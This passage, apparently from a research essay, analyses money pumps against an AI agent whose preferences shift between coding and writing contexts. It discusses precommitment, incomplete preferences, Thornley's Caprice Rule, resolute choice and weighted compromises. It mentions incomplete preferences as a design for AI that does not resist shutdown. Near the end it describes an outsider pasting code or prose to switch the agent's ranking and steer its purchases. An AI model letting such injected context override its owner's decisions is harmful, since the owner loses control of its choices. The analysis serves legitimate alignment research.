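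A single lock can cost the year-end agent up to 3 credits, but the ruinous version of the pump also works against this agent. Suppose that ten sessions remain, again starting with coding, and that the agent holds A. In the tenth session, the seller will offer to swap A for B for free. In the ninth he will offer to lock in A for 1 credit, and in the eighth to swap A for B permanently for 2 credits. The offers keep alternating, and the price rises by 1 credit with each earlier session, so in the first session he will offer to lock in A for 9 credits. Accepting any offer ends the series.

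In the ninth session, the agent would pay 1 credit for A rather than end with B. In the eighth, it would pay 2 credits for B rather than end with A after paying 1 credit, because B is worth 3 credits more to it while writing and costs only 1 credit more. The same comparison applies in each earlier session. In the first, the agent pays 9 credits to keep A, because it expects that it would otherwise pay 8 credits for B in the second. Those 9 credits are three times the most it would pay to have A instead of B, and it would have kept A without paying anything if it had refused all ten times.

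### Strotz on binding one's later self

In the coding session, though, the lock seems worth buying, since it costs 1 credit and prevents a loss of 3. Strotz (1956) defended purchases of this kind in *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*. He studied a consumer who gives less weight to satisfactions the further away they are, and who may reconsider a plan as time passes.

Suppose that a consumer gives weights of 1, 0.6 and 0.5 to satisfactions today, tomorrow and the day after. She can have a treat worth 10 on Tuesday or one worth 14 on Wednesday. On Monday the treats are worth 6 and 7 to her, so she plans to wait. On Tuesday they are worth 10 and 8.4, so she takes the Tuesday treat, even though she has learned nothing new. Strotz proved that, in his model, a consumer is certain to keep to such plans only if the weights shrink by a constant factor, as 1, 0.8 and 0.64 do.

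Strotz saw "nothing patently irrational" in being at odds with oneself over time, provided one takes it into account. He described two ways of doing so. Under consistent planning, the consumer chooses the best plan among those she will follow, which is the idea behind backward induction. Under precommitment, she removes the later choice or attaches a penalty to it, and Strotz thought people were often "willing even to pay a price" for this. His examples were Christmas clubs, which are savings schemes with low returns, and his own decision to have his salary paid over twelve months instead of nine, which meant giving up interest he could have used.

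The year-end agent predicts what it will do in the writing session and then pays to prevent it. If Strotz is right, its choice in the coding session is rational, and any fault must lie in its having two rankings.

Strotz's saver, however, pays for protection against a temptation that exists anyway, whereas the seller of licences creates the temptation himself, by promising a free swap, and then charges for protection against it. If somebody else offered the free swap, the agent would still lose the credit, but the fee would pay for a real service, at least according to the agent's preferences in the coding session.

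### What the pump needs

The lock works because the licence outlasts the session in which the agent pays for it. If the agent got and used up each licence in the same session, no later choice could undo an earlier one. Both rankings must also concern the same later result, which is why the pump fails in the session version. A seller cannot exploit a coding assistant that prefers short variable names in one file and long ones in another, as long as each preference concerns only its own file.

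The agent must also pay in something that both rankings value, or the payment won't be a loss by every ranking. Suppose again that credits expire at the end of each session. An agent that spent one coding credit on the lock has a worse result than A for free according to its coding ranking, but not according to its writing ranking, because an expired credit makes no difference to its position in that ranking.

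The pump works only if the change of context is fairly predictable or within the seller's control. If the agent thinks that the writing session will take place with probability q, the lock is worth 3q credits to it while coding, so it pays the fee of 1 credit only if q is above 1/3. If the writing session never comes, the agent has still paid the fee, though it would have kept the licence without the lock. Strotz thought that people do not bind themselves more often because they cannot be sure what they will want or what will be on offer, so they also pay to keep their options open.

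The pump also requires that the agent have no free way to bind itself. If it could lock in A at no cost, it would do so in the coding session and end the year with A and all its credits. It would have the wrong licence according to the writing ranking, but the result would not be dominated. With free locks, whichever session comes first determines which licence the agent keeps.

Competition can have the same effect. Laibson and Yariv (2007) showed in *Safety in Markets* that competitive markets protect many consumers whose preferences change over time and whom a monopolist could have exploited. In their model, the value of consumption in one period does not depend on consumption in another, and in equilibrium no consumer takes part in a series of trades that strictly reduces what she started with. For example, if the lock costs nothing to supply, a rival will offer it for half a credit, another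 for a quarter, and eventually it will be free.

Trading costs weaken this protection, since competition cannot push a fee below the cost of providing the service. In an earlier version of the same work, Yariv and Laibson (2004) concluded that, with such costs, series of trades that lose money overall are plausible only when agents misjudge their own future behaviour. The ten plain swaps fit this conclusion, since the short-sighted agent lost 10 credits and the agent with foresight lost none.

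What someone buys does not always show that their preferences have changed. Selden and Wei (2015), in *Changing Tastes and Effective Consistency*, studied consumers whose changing preferences lead to the same spending as a single fixed utility function, whether or not they foresee the change. Suppose a woman has 12 units of wealth to spend over three periods, all prices are 1, and her utility is logarithmic, so she divides her wealth in proportion to the weights she gives the periods. In the first period her weights are 1, ½ and ½, so she spends 6 and plans to spend 3 in each of the other two. In the second period her weights for the last two periods are 1 and ½, so she spends 4 of the remaining 6 and leaves 2 for the third. Someone with fixed weights of 1, ⅔ and ⅓ would also spend 6, 4 and 2.

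Selden and Wei point out that an exploiter could still take money from such a consumer with carefully chosen trades. But they prove that this cannot happen in a competitive market with known prices, and their result covers some preferences that Laibson and Yariv's does not. A switch in an agent's ranking is therefore not enough to cause a loss, which also depends on what the agent can buy and from whom.

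### Preferences that depend on events

A seller designing offers also needs to know how the agent will value the goods in the circumstances where it receives them. *The Extended Money Pump Argument* (Mongin 2012) raised this problem for a pump that Gustafsson published in 2010. That pump targets an agent that is indifferent between a and b and between b and c, but prefers a to c. These preferences violate transitivity without forming a cycle of strict preferences, so the standard pump does not apply.

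Gustafsson's solution was to offer three lotteries that depend on which of three events occurs.

| | Event 1 | Event 2 | Event 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| L₁ | a | b | c |
| L₂ | b | c | a |
| L₃ | c | a | b |

The agent prefers L₂ to L₁, because it is indifferent between their prizes in the first two events and prefers a to c in the third. By the same reasoning, it prefers L₃ to L₂ and L₁ to L₃. These strict preferences form a cycle, so a trader can use the lotteries to pump money from the agent.

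Mongin replied that the agent's preferences may depend on the event. In his example, a rock climber is choosing between Mont Blanc (4,810 metres), Monte Rosa (4,633) and Gran Paradiso (4,061) for next year but does not know how fit he will be. The three climbs will be equally dull if he is in excellent shape and equally horrendous if he is in mediocre shape. He will care about height only if his fitness is fair, and then only when the difference is large enough.

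Let the three events be excellent, mediocre and fair fitness. The climber still prefers L₂ to L₁, because of the third event, but he is indifferent between L₃ and each of the others. This removes the cycle, and Mongin shows that no other assignment of the three climbs to these events restores it. Using a roulette wheel instead does not avoid the difficulty, because the climber will still be uncertain about his fitness when the wheel stops.

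Mongin's objection limits Gustafsson's extension of the money pump but does not affect the pump against strict cycles. It also does not defend the year-end agent, whose valuation of a licence on the last day of the year depends on when it chooses, not on what happens afterwards. But the objection is a reason for caution about inferring from an agent's choices in one context that a pump must exist. For example, the climber may prefer Mont Blanc to Gran Paradiso only on the assumption that he is fairly fit, even if he never mentions it.

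### Two stages as two players

Strotz compared the consumer to a family of brothers. The eldest controls the income from the family estate, and each year he dies and the next brother takes over. Each brother has his own view of how to share the money. Strotz concluded that asking what is best for one person over time raises the familiar problems of comparing the interests of different people.

*Options and Diachronic Tragedy* (Hedden 2013) uses a similar comparison to defend agents that lose money in this way. One of its cases, borrowed from the philosopher Derek Parfit, is a Russian nobleman who is left-wing at 20 and knows that he will be right-wing by middle age. At 20 he can sign a contract that will give $50,000 of his future inheritance to left-wing causes, and at 60 he will be able to give another $50,000 to right-wing causes. At each age he prefers to donate, whatever he does at the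 other age. But the two donations cancel out, and at both ages he would rather keep the money than make both donations.

Hedden notes that this is a Prisoner's Dilemma between two stages of one person. In a Prisoner's Dilemma, each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection.

The lock does not quite have this structure, because while coding, the agent would rather not pay if it could count on refusing B later. A small change to the licence case produces a true Prisoner's Dilemma. Suppose a coin toss will decide which licence the agent has at the end of the year. In the coding session, the agent can pay 1 credit to raise the chance of A by 50 percentage points, and in the writing session it can do the same for B. Each rise is worth 1.5 credits by the ranking of the session in which the agent buys it. Each cell gives the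 value of the result compared with the free coin toss, first by the coding ranking and then by the writing ranking.

| | Pays in the writing session | Does not pay in the writing session |
|---|---|---|
| Pays in the coding session | −2, −2 | 0.5, −2.5 |
| Does not pay in the coding session | −2.5, 0.5 | 0, 0 |

In each session the agent does better by paying, whatever it does in the other session. It ends up with the coin toss it already had and 2 fewer credits. As in Dougherty's pump, the agent doesn't need to predict its later choices.

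When two prisoners both defect, people do not usually call them irrational, either individually or as a pair. Hedden thinks we should treat the stages of one person in the same way. He argues that an agent's options at any time are only the decisions it is able to make at that time. The coding agent can decide whether to pay now, but without some way to bind itself it cannot also settle what it will do in the writing session. Never paying is therefore not an option for it in either session. Each of its two decisions is right by the ranking it has at the time, so it did nothing that it ought not to have done.

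Hedden applies this defence to cyclic preferences as well, and Gustafsson rejects it there. A Prisoner's Dilemma requires players with different preferences, but all the stages of Mr. S. have the same preferences, so one would expect them to be able to avoid a result they all think is worse. Gustafsson adds that the stages act one after another and know what the earlier ones chose, so they should have no trouble coordinating.

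Neither part of this answer works for the year-end agent. Its stages in coding sessions rank the two licences in the opposite order from its stages in writing sessions. Even if all these stages share a disposition to value A while coding and B while writing, they have no common aim for the end of the year. Knowing what the earlier stage did does not help either. An agent that learns in the writing session that it refused the lock still prefers to take B. Because it can foresee this, it pays for the lock.

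Another of Gustafsson's arguments might extend further. Some philosophers object that an agent facing the Upfront Money Pump cannot secure A for free, because it cannot make its later self refuse the other offers. Gustafsson replies that he is criticising the structure of the agent's preferences, not its first choice, and that this structure is why the agent cannot secure A. One could similarly say that the year-end agent cannot keep A for free because its rankings conflict.

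That is true, but it shows less about the year-end agent than about Mr. S., whose conflicting preferences all belong to a single ranking that he has at one time. The year-end agent's preferences, like the nobleman's, conflict only across times, and Hedden observes that philosophers have been reluctant to call changes of preference irrational merely because they can lead to such losses. Anyone who calls the year-end agent irrational because of the lock therefore has to explain why the nobleman's change of politics is not irrational too, or accept that it is. One possible explanation is that the year-end agent knows it will return to its old ranking and so has more reason to seek a compromise between the two, but this does not show that either ranking is mistaken.

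Hedden also distinguishes harmful attitudes from irrational ones. An inflated view of one's own talents can make one happier and more successful, but that does not make an accurate view irrational. The philosopher Samuel Fullhart similarly argues that a theory of how to act can be consistent and useful as a guide even when following it leads to results that are bad by its own aims.

An owner who pays for the agent's credits may not care how philosophers classify the loss. Rabinowicz (2014), in *Safeguards of a Disunified Mind*, interprets money pumps in a way that suits this practical concern. He argues that exploitation works only on agents that decide issues separately. An agent that could make one binding choice about the whole series would never pick a result that it ranks below another available one. Money pumps therefore support the advice that an agent should satisfy certain constraints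 if it is going to decide issues one at a time.

Rabinowicz thinks this advice has more force for choices spread over time than for choices made all at once. Someone who faces several offers at once can usually consider them together, but may not have enough control over their future choices to carry out a joint decision about later offers. The year-end agent could avoid paying for the lock if, while writing, it would still carry out a decision to refuse B. Philosophers call this resolute choice, and the next section examines whether it can be rational.

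## Avoiding exploitation without one fixed ranking

The year-end agent pays for the lock even though it understands every offer. A single ranking for all sessions would prevent the loss, but a less drastic change might also work. The agent could keep its rankings and change only how it uses them over a series of choices. Whether this prevents the loss depends on what the agent can remember, how far ahead it can see, and whether it will carry out decisions while writing that it made while coding.

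### What invulnerability requires

An agent that refuses every offer is safe from money pumps but misses every gain. In 2001 the economists Robin Cubitt and Robert Sugden formally defined invulnerability to money pumps and added a requirement of maximal opportunism, which concerns taking gains as well as avoiding losses. They showed that behaviour can meet both requirements while satisfying none of the standard consistency conditions. They recovered the standard theory, in which choices fit a single ordering and obey the sure-thing principle, only by combining maximal opportunism with two further conditions. Anyone who wants to derive expected utility theory from the need to avoid money pumps therefore has to defend those two conditions as well.

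*Let's look for coherence theorems* describes a game in which an option can be undominated without maximising expected utility. A player either passes or names a whole number, and wins a prize unless the number matches a hidden one, which brings a loss. Passing is not dominated, because any number might be the hidden one. But passing does not maximise expected utility, whatever the player believes. If the prize adds G to the player's utility and the loss subtracts L, naming a number is better than passing whenever the probability of a match is below G/(G + L). The probabilities of infinitely many numbers sum to 1, so some number always has a probability below that threshold.

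The example needs infinitely many numbers. With ten equally likely numbers, passing would be optimal for a player who minded the loss more than nine times as much as they wanted the prize. A reader of the post also objected that someone who passes whatever the odds misses out on money. That seems right, and it means avoiding dominated results is a fairly low standard.

Ahmed (2020), in *What rationality is*, proposes a different one. Let T be a series of decisions and T* the set of results it could lead to. C(T*) contains the results that the agent would accept in a direct choice from that whole set, and C*(T) contains the results that its choices along the way might produce. The agent is rational if, for every T,

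C*(T) ⊆ C(T*).

Someone fails this test if she wants exactly one glass of wine at a party but always takes the larger of any two amounts. If she accepts a first glass, she will accept a second, so she ends up with none or two. She can see that she wanted neither, and if she looks ahead, she would pay the host to stop at one. The test therefore gives irrational people a reason to change that they can appreciate themselves, which is what Ahmed wants from a theory of rationality.

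The test does not require property α, under which an agent that chooses an option from a menu still chooses it when other options are removed. Suppose a woman prefers apples to bananas, bananas to cherries and cherries to apples, but would accept an apple or a banana from a menu of all three. She violates property α because she turns down the banana once the cherry is removed. If the three fruits are divided among several menus and she picks a menu first, she can pick one that contains a banana. From any such menu she takes a banana or an apple, so she can always get a fruit she would accept from the full menu, despite her cyclic preferences.

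Ahmed applies the same reasoning to Rabinowicz's trader, who makes three offers and repeats any that the agent refuses. An agent that would accept any result except its original holding minus the fees can refuse the first offer, because two swaps are not enough to return it to that holding. This takes foresight but no memory, since the agent considers only the results it can still reach.

Sen's dinner guest, who never takes the largest piece of cake on a plate, passes the test only if a piece's rank on its plate is part of the outcome. If she must first choose between a plate with the small and medium pieces and a plate with the small and large pieces, she ends up with the small piece either way, although she would have taken the medium one from a plate of all three.

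The year-end agent fails too. When the seller offers the lock, the agent can end up with A for free, A with 1 credit less, or B. It would choose A for free while coding and B while writing, but it gets A with 1 credit less.

### One incomplete ranking in place of several

Suppose the agent combines its two rankings into one, and prefers X to Y only if both of them do. Let A+ be licence A plus 1 credit. The values in credits are:

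| | Coding ranking | Writing ranking |
|---|---|---|
| A+ | 4 | 1 |
| A | 3 | 0 |
| B | 0 | 3 |

The agent prefers A+ to A and cannot compare B with either of them, so its combined ranking is incomplete but transitive. The session can still affect what the agent chooses when it has no preference, so that it takes A over B while coding and B over A while writing, but the session no longer changes what the agent prefers.

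This agent is open to a simple pump. It starts with A+, and the seller offers to swap it for B. The agent may accept, because it does not prefer A+ to B. The seller then offers to swap B for A, and the agent may accept that too. If it does, it ends with A, which both rankings place below A+.

Gustafsson, who traces this pump to the philosopher Ruth Chang, calls it non-forcing because the agent could equally well keep B at the second offer, in which case the seller has only exchanged one licence for another. But if the agent considers each offer separately and lets the session break ties, a seller can ensure that the pump works by offering B in a writing session and then A in a coding session.

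### The Caprice Rule

Elliott Thornley, a philosopher who hopes to use incomplete preferences to design AI systems that do not resist shutdown, has proposed a remedy called the Caprice Rule. The agent must not make a series of trades if another available series leads to something at least as good by all of the agent's rankings and better by at least one. It may choose arbitrarily among the rest. The agent therefore never settles for something worse than an option it has already turned down, so once it has given up A+ for B, it must refuse A.

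The rule also limits what the seller can earn from paid swaps. Suppose the agent starts with B and is offered a swap for 1 credit in each of ten sessions. It may keep B throughout, or pay once for A and stay there, since A with 1 credit less is better than B by the coding ranking (2 against 0), though worse by the writing ranking (−1 against 3). It may not then swap back, because B with 2 credits less is worse by both rankings than the B it started with. The seller therefore earns at most 1 credit, whereas the short-sighted year-end agent paid 10.

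Thornley argues that the rule never makes an agent act against its preferences, provided that its strict preferences are transitive, it knows all the offers in advance and it can predict its own later choices. If such an agent passes up an option, it can still reach at least one result that is not worse than that option. It can therefore always make an acceptable choice later without taking something worse than the alternative in front of it.

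The rule never conflicts with the preferences that the two rankings share, but it can conflict with either ranking taken alone, as the lock shows. The rule forbids buying the lock, because the agent could keep A for free by refusing both offers. But suppose the agent foresees that it will take B in the writing session. By the coding ranking, the lock is worth 2 credits and B is worth 0, so refusing the lock gives up 2 credits of value. An agent that acts on its coding ranking while coding would therefore break the rule and buy the lock.

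The rule requires memory, because an agent that forgot about A+ would have no reason to refuse A. The agent also needs foresight to secure gains. Suppose it holds A, and the seller offers to swap A for B and then B for A+. An agent that only looks back may refuse the first swap and keep A. The Caprice Rule requires the agent to accept the first swap, because one of the available series of swaps ends with A+.

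Surprises are a problem for the part of the rule that concerns past options. A comment under *Let's look for coherence theorems* describes a hypothetical woman who turns down her first suitor, finds all the later ones worse, and refuses them on principle. Suppose the agent gives up A+ for B, but the seller unexpectedly withdraws B and only A is left. Both rankings place A above having no licence. A policy of never accepting anything worse than an option already turned down would forbid A, so it needs an exception for events the agent could not have foreseen.

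Gustafsson denies that a rational agent has to refuse A even when nothing surprising happens. Once the agent holds B, it can no longer get A+, so A+ should not affect its choice between A and B. He thinks the mistake was giving up A+, since this might lead to A and could not lead to anything the agent prefers to A+. He therefore recommends caution at the first offer. But he also shows that a cautious agent with incomplete preferences can be forced to pay. In the example, the agent starts with A and gets up to four offers, which stop as soon as it accepts one.

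1. Pay 1 credit and keep A.
2. Pay 2 credits and keep A.
3. Swap A for B for free.
4. Swap A for B for 1 credit.

At the fourth offer, the agent might keep A or pay for B. At the third, a cautious agent takes B, because refusing might lead it to pay for B later and cannot lead to anything it prefers. The second offer is therefore a choice between A with 2 credits less and B, and the agent might take either. At the first, refusing might cost it 2 credits instead of 1 and cannot lead to anything it prefers to A with 1 credit less. So it accepts the first offer and pays 1 credit for a licence it could have kept for free.

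An agent that follows the Caprice Rule refuses the first two offers. It then either takes B at the third or keeps A at the fourth, where it will not pay for a licence it has just turned down for free. Gustafsson replies that even an agent certain of its own policy cannot justify an early choice this way, because whether a choice is rational cannot depend on what the agent will in fact do later. That may be right about rationality, but whether the agent loses credits does depend on what it does later, and it loses nothing by sticking to a policy when it has no preference between two options.

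*Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* gives a more general proof. Under its rule, the agent picks from the plans that are acceptable at the time of choosing, and the plan it picks must not have been dominated earlier by any of the others. An agent that follows this rule with backward induction never ends up with a dominated result, even if chance events intervene. An agent that makes a new plan at every step also avoids dominated results if the probabilities of those events do not depend on what it plans to do afterwards. The preferences need not be transitive, as long as no cycle among them contains a strict preference.

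### A contract between the rankings

Even if an agent with an incomplete ranking can avoid losses, it might do better with a complete one. Wentworth and Lorell (2023), in *Why Not Subagents?*, argue that it would, reversing a view Wentworth had published four years earlier. They model the agent as a group of subagents, each with its own ranking and a veto over trades. In their example, John and David share a pizza and change the topping only if both agree. John likes pepperoni best, then mushroom, then anchovy, while David likes anchovy best, then pepperoni, then mushroom. Both would like to switch from mushroom to pepperoni, but if they have to switch to anchovy first, John vetoes that step and David would veto the next. Both can gain by signing a contract in which each gives up one veto.

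Sometimes the contract has to include a lottery. Suppose the agent with two licences has a ⅓ chance of holding A with the option to swap it for B, and a ⅔ chance of holding B with the option to swap it for A+. It would refuse the swap to B because B is worse on the coding ranking, and the swap to A+ because A+ is worse on the writing ranking. But before it learns which swap it will face, it can commit to a contract that is better on both rankings than refusing both swaps.

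| | Chance of A | Chance of B | Chance of A+ | Coding value | Writing value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both vetoes stay | ⅓ | ⅔ | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Both vetoes go | 0 | ⅓ | ⅔ | 8/3 | 5/3 |
| Coding veto goes, and a coin decides the writing veto | 0 | ⅔ | ⅓ | 4/3 | 7/3 |

Dropping both vetoes is worse by the writing ranking. With the coin, the chance of B stays at ⅔ and the ⅓ chance of A becomes a chance of A+, which is an improvement by both rankings. After the toss, the agent either ranks A+ above B and B above A, or treats A+ and B as tied above A. A utility function can represent either set of preferences.

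Wentworth and Lorell claim that such a contract is available whenever an agent prefers one option to another and cannot compare a third with either. If so, only an agent that already maximises a utility function would have nothing to gain from one. They present the argument as a sketch and point out that it assumes the subagents agree about which offers are likely. It also assumes that the subagents look ahead when they sign the contract but not when they trade.

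Thornley's answer focuses on that last assumption. An agent that looks ahead and follows the Caprice Rule will go from A to B to A+ when it sees that it can, so it does not need a contract. An agent that cannot see ahead may miss A+, but it won't know this, so it has no reason to change its preferences. On this view, the argument shows only that a far-sighted designer may have reason to give a short-sighted agent complete preferences.

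Even the designer's reason depends on which offers are likely. Suppose that half the time the agent can reach A+ only by choosing B first, and half the time it can reach an improved B only by choosing A first. If the agent chooses A with probability p, it misses an improvement with probability ½p + ½(1 − p) = ½. This holds for every p, so committing the agent to one licence does not help.

An agent that applied the Caprice Rule to the swaps in the table would also have to reject the plan of keeping both vetoes, because both rankings prefer the plan with the coin. It could gain everything the contract offers by choosing its plan before learning which swap it would face and then keeping to it. So the dispute is more about whether coordinating its rankings leaves the agent with a complete ranking than about whether it should coordinate them.

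### Whether memory amounts to a complete ranking

Critics of the Caprice Rule say that an agent following it gradually completes its ranking. Whenever the agent meets two options it cannot compare, it picks one and from then on behaves consistently with that choice, as if it had formed a preference. On this view, an observer who waits long enough will see the agent behave like a utility maximiser.

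Thornley accepts that the agent's choices can fill in gaps in its ranking over time, but the ranking would become complete only after a sufficiently wide range of choices, which might take very long or never happen. *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* identifies limits on this process for an agent that does not know which options it will face later. If no new options appear, the agent fills in no gaps. If new ones do appear, the number of options it cannot compare with one another limits how much it can fill in, however many choices it makes.

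The post also distinguishes what an agent chose from what it was free to choose. A hungry and thirsty mule that cannot compare hay with water may pick the hay at random and set off towards it. After a few steps we can predict where the mule will end up, but it still does not prefer hay to water.

The licence example suggests that an observer could tell the difference by comparing agents with different histories. An agent that gave up A+ for B refuses to swap B for A, but an agent with the same preferences that started with B may accept that swap. No single ranking of A and B fits both choices, unless the outcomes include what each agent turned down. A critic who has seen only one history can reasonably say that a complete ranking explains it just as well.

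### Resolute choice

The year-end agent prefers B to A while writing, so it needs more than a rule for breaking ties. The philosopher Edward McClennen developed resolute choice, which means carrying out a plan one has adopted even when one would otherwise choose differently. Writers on AI safety call a similar idea "updatelessness".

Suppose the agent in the coding session resolves to refuse both the lock and B. If it can rely on itself to follow through, it keeps A and pays nothing, which is better than paying for the lock on both rankings. The philosopher David Gauthier gave this kind of reason for keeping to a plan.

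Gustafsson answers that the reason is good when the agent adopts the plan but not later. In the writing session, the lock is no longer possible, and the alternative to keeping A is B, which the agent values at 3 credits more than A. If its preferences already reflect everything it cares about, refusing B means choosing what it thinks is worse.

The agent might instead change its ranking when it adopts the plan, so that it no longer wants B, but this would not justify the ranking it gave up. Or the plan might make the agent unable to accept B. Gustafsson finds it implausible that ordinary plans do this, since people can usually still break them. If the agent can bind itself to a plan, the description of the problem should include doing so as an extra option, and an exploiter could construct a case in which that option is too expensive to use.

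These objections concern whether a resolute agent would be rational, not whether one could be built. *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* treats resolute choice as the easiest way to guarantee invulnerability, because a resolute agent never carries out a plan that was inferior at the time of choosing. The agent needs the foresight to pick a good plan, the memory to know what it picked, and the self-control to give up something it wants at the time. In the licence case, it gives up 3 credits of value in the writing session to save a fee of 1.

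### Caring about what might have been

A resolute agent would not have to choose against its preferences if it cared about keeping to its plan, or about not being exploited. In the writing session, it would then choose between "A, as planned" and "B, by breaking the plan", and it might prefer the first. Gustafsson rejects such concerns because the lost opportunity is a sunk cost.

Gustafsson argues that this objection also applies to pumps that take the agent's money at the first offer, before it has lost anything. The agent can predict that it will not keep A for free even if it refuses to pay, because it will accept a later offer. On Gustafsson's view, it should therefore already treat the free licence as lost.

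The economist Mark Machina gave an example in which looking back seems reasonable. A mother has two children, Abigail and Benjamin, and one treat that she cannot divide. She does not mind which of them gets it, but she would rather toss a coin than simply hand it to either. Expected utility theory cannot represent this preference if the only outcomes are "Abigail gets it" and "Benjamin gets it", because the two then have the same utility, and so does an even chance of each.

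The coin comes up heads, and Abigail wins. If the mother considered only what she could still do, she would be back where she started, with a treat, two children and a coin, so she would want to toss again and would keep tossing forever. Instead she gives the treat to Abigail because Benjamin has had his chance. Her preference now depends on the fact that Benjamin could have won, even though he didn't.

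Gustafsson replies that the mother cares about fairness, and that Abigail getting the treat fairly is a different outcome from Abigail getting it unfairly. If outcomes are described this way, the mother does not need to give any weight to options that are no longer available. This explains her choice, but it also makes a fact about the past part of the description of an outcome. The objection to resolute agents must then be that they care about the wrong part of the past, and Gustafsson has to argue separately that fairness is worth caring about and keeping to a plan is not.

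One clear difference is that the mother still wants the decision to be fair after the toss, whereas the year-end agent has no aim for the end of the year that lasts from one session to the next. But suppose that in every session the agent wants its coding and writing rankings to have an equal chance of deciding which licence it ends up with. If it tosses a coin and A wins, it has the mother's reason to refuse when the seller offers B in the next writing session. To act on that reason, it must remember how the coin fell, and while writing it must value the fairness of the toss at more than the 3 credits that B would add.

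## Which conflicts exploitation gives an agent reason to settle

An agent with hundreds of contexts has far more conflicts between its rankings than it could settle, but most of them do it no harm. It loses when two contexts rank the same lasting thing in opposite ways, when different contexts govern different decisions and it has no rate for trading one decision against another, or when somebody else can switch the context at will. These problems need different repairs, but none of the repairs requires the agent to have the same ranking in every context.

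### Opposite rankings of one lasting thing

The year-end agent loses credits on swaps that cancel out and on locks against its own later choices. Both losses stop if the same licence wins in every session. One way to arrange this is to judge anything that outlasts a session by a weighted average of the two rankings, with a weight of w on coding and 1 − w on writing. Ending the year with A rather than B is then worth

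3w − 3(1 − w) = 6w − 3

credits, whatever session the agent is in. With w = 0.6, A is worth 0.6 credits more than B, so an agent that holds A keeps it, refuses the free swap and has no use for a lock. With w = 0.4, the agent takes B for free and stays with it.

Neither result is dominated, because A is best by the coding ranking and B is best by the writing ranking. The threat of exploitation therefore gives the agent a reason to settle on some weight, but no reason to prefer 0.6 to 0.4, even though the weight determines which licence it chooses.

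Choosing a compromise can also be a mistake. Suppose that on both rankings the better of A and B is worth 3 credits, the worse is worth 0, and a licence C is worth 1. Neither A nor B dominates C, but a coin toss between A and B is worth 1.5 credits on both rankings, so an agent that settled on C would pay up to half a credit to have the toss instead. No weighting of the rankings selects C, because C always scores 1, while A and B score 3w and 3(1 − w), and at least one of these is always 1.5 or more.

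### No exchange rate between contexts

Suppose that the agent will also end the year with one of two storage plans, P or Q. While coding, it values A over B by 3 credits and P over Q by 1. While writing, it values B over A by 1 credit and Q over P by 3. The four possible results have these values in credits:

| Result | Coding ranking | Writing ranking |
|---|---|---|
| A and P | 4 | 0 |
| A and Q | 3 | 3 |
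| B and P | 1 | 1 |
| B and Q | 0 | 4 |

If the storage plan comes up for renewal in a coding session and the licence in a writing session, the agent picks P and then B. Each ranking values P and B together at 1 credit, and A and Q together at 3. The loss came from the renewal dates; nobody tricked the agent or charged it a fee. If the dates had been swapped, the agent would have ended up with A and Q without any coordination.

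Foresight does not help the agent, because P adds 1 credit by the coding ranking whichever licence it picks later, and B adds 1 credit by the writing ranking whichever plan it already has. The two sessions are therefore in a Prisoner's Dilemma, and they end up with P and B although both rankings place A and Q higher. A broker could charge 1 credit for a contract committing the agent to A and Q. The agent would gain by both rankings if it signed, but it would be paying for something it could have had for free.

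A weighted average removes the loss. A beats B if 3w > 1 − w, or w > ¼. Q beats P if 3(1 − w) > w, or w < ¾. With any weight between ¼ and ¾, the agent chooses A and Q. With a lower weight it chooses B and Q, and with a higher one A and P. No weight leads it to choose B and P.

So an agent with w = 0.3 and an agent with w = 0.7 both avoid the loss and make the same choices, and neither can learn from avoiding it which weight is right. Their choices within sessions don't determine the weight either, for the same reason that they didn't determine the scales a_c. Stating both rankings in credits gives them a common unit but doesn't determine how much each should count.

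Further decisions can narrow the range. Suppose the agent must also choose between R and S, where R is better by 2 credits for coding and S is better by 2 for writing. An agent that gives coding a weight above ½ picks R, and one that gives it a weight below ½ picks S. With A and Q already fixed, adding R makes the whole package worth 5 for coding and 3 for writing, and adding S makes it worth 3 and 5, so neither choice is dominated. An agent that picks R has narrowed its weight to between ½ and ¾, but no possible loss gave it a reason to pick R over S.

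The weight has to be reasonably stable. If it is 0.8 in coding sessions and 0.2 in writing sessions, the agent picks P while coding and B while writing, as it did at the start. A smaller shift, between 0.7 and 0.3, does no harm in this example.

A recent result about moral uncertainty has a similar structure. One standard method for an agent that is unsure which moral view is right is to score each action by every view, weight the scores by its credence in each view, and choose the action with the highest total. *Accounting for Context* (2026) shows that when the weight given to the views depends on context, this method may violate the weak Pareto property, which requires that an action every view prefers also win overall. This can happen when the credences depend on the action. Suppose that one view gives actions X and Y scores of 6 and 5, and another gives them 2 and 1. With any fixed credences,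 X wins by 1. But if the agent's credence in the first view is 0.2 in the circumstances of X and 0.8 in those of Y, then X scores 1.2 + 1.6 = 2.8, Y scores 4 + 0.2 = 4.2, and Y wins.

*Accounting for Context* concludes that researchers should reassess the criteria for judging such methods in context-dependent settings. That may be right for some criteria, but an agent has strong reason to keep this one, because without it the agent would sometimes choose a result that all of its rankings place below another available result.

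### A trigger that someone else controls

The seller of licences could earn at most one fee each time the session changed. Suppose he can now change it himself, because pasting a few lines of code into the conversation activates the agent's coding ranking and pasting a paragraph of prose activates its writing ranking. He can paste code and sell A, then paste prose and sell B, and repeat this a hundred times in an afternoon. The short-sighted year-end agent then loses 200 credits, as fast as Mr. S. could lose money to the dean.

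In the session version, pasted code may also lead the agent to mistake a writing session for a coding session and buy A. It can protect itself by getting better at recognising sessions, for example by checking which task its owner assigned. The year-end agent makes no such mistake, because pasted code does activate its coding ranking, and that ranking favours A. It needs a fixed weight for lasting things, or a memory that stops it from paying to go back to a licence it gave up.

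Memory protects the agent's credits but still lets the seller control the outcome. If he wants the agent to end the year with A, he can paste some code and offer a free lock. The agent accepts, loses nothing and gets the best result by its coding ranking. The result is not dominated, so no money-pump argument applies. The agent's owner might object strongly, since an outsider has made the decision. A fixed weight would have prevented this too, so there is a reason to adopt one even when no credits would be wasted.

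### What can stay as it is

None of these repairs affects values about what happens within a context. The agent can still want A for coding and B for writing, or short variable names in one file and long ones in another. It can also keep any stable exchange rate, however lopsided, and any complicated or local aim. If it wants the comments in one particular program to rhyme and doesn't care about rhyme anywhere else, no seller can exploit that difference.

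Grace expects agents that become more coherent to mostly end up "similar to their starting point but less conflicted". In her example, a creature is indifferent to buying red balls at any price between ten and fifteen blue balls. It is more likely to settle on a price of twelve than to develop a passion for some exact sequence of trades, or for riding dolphins. The agent that faces two decisions has the same kind of freedom, because it can settle on any weight from ¼ to ¾.

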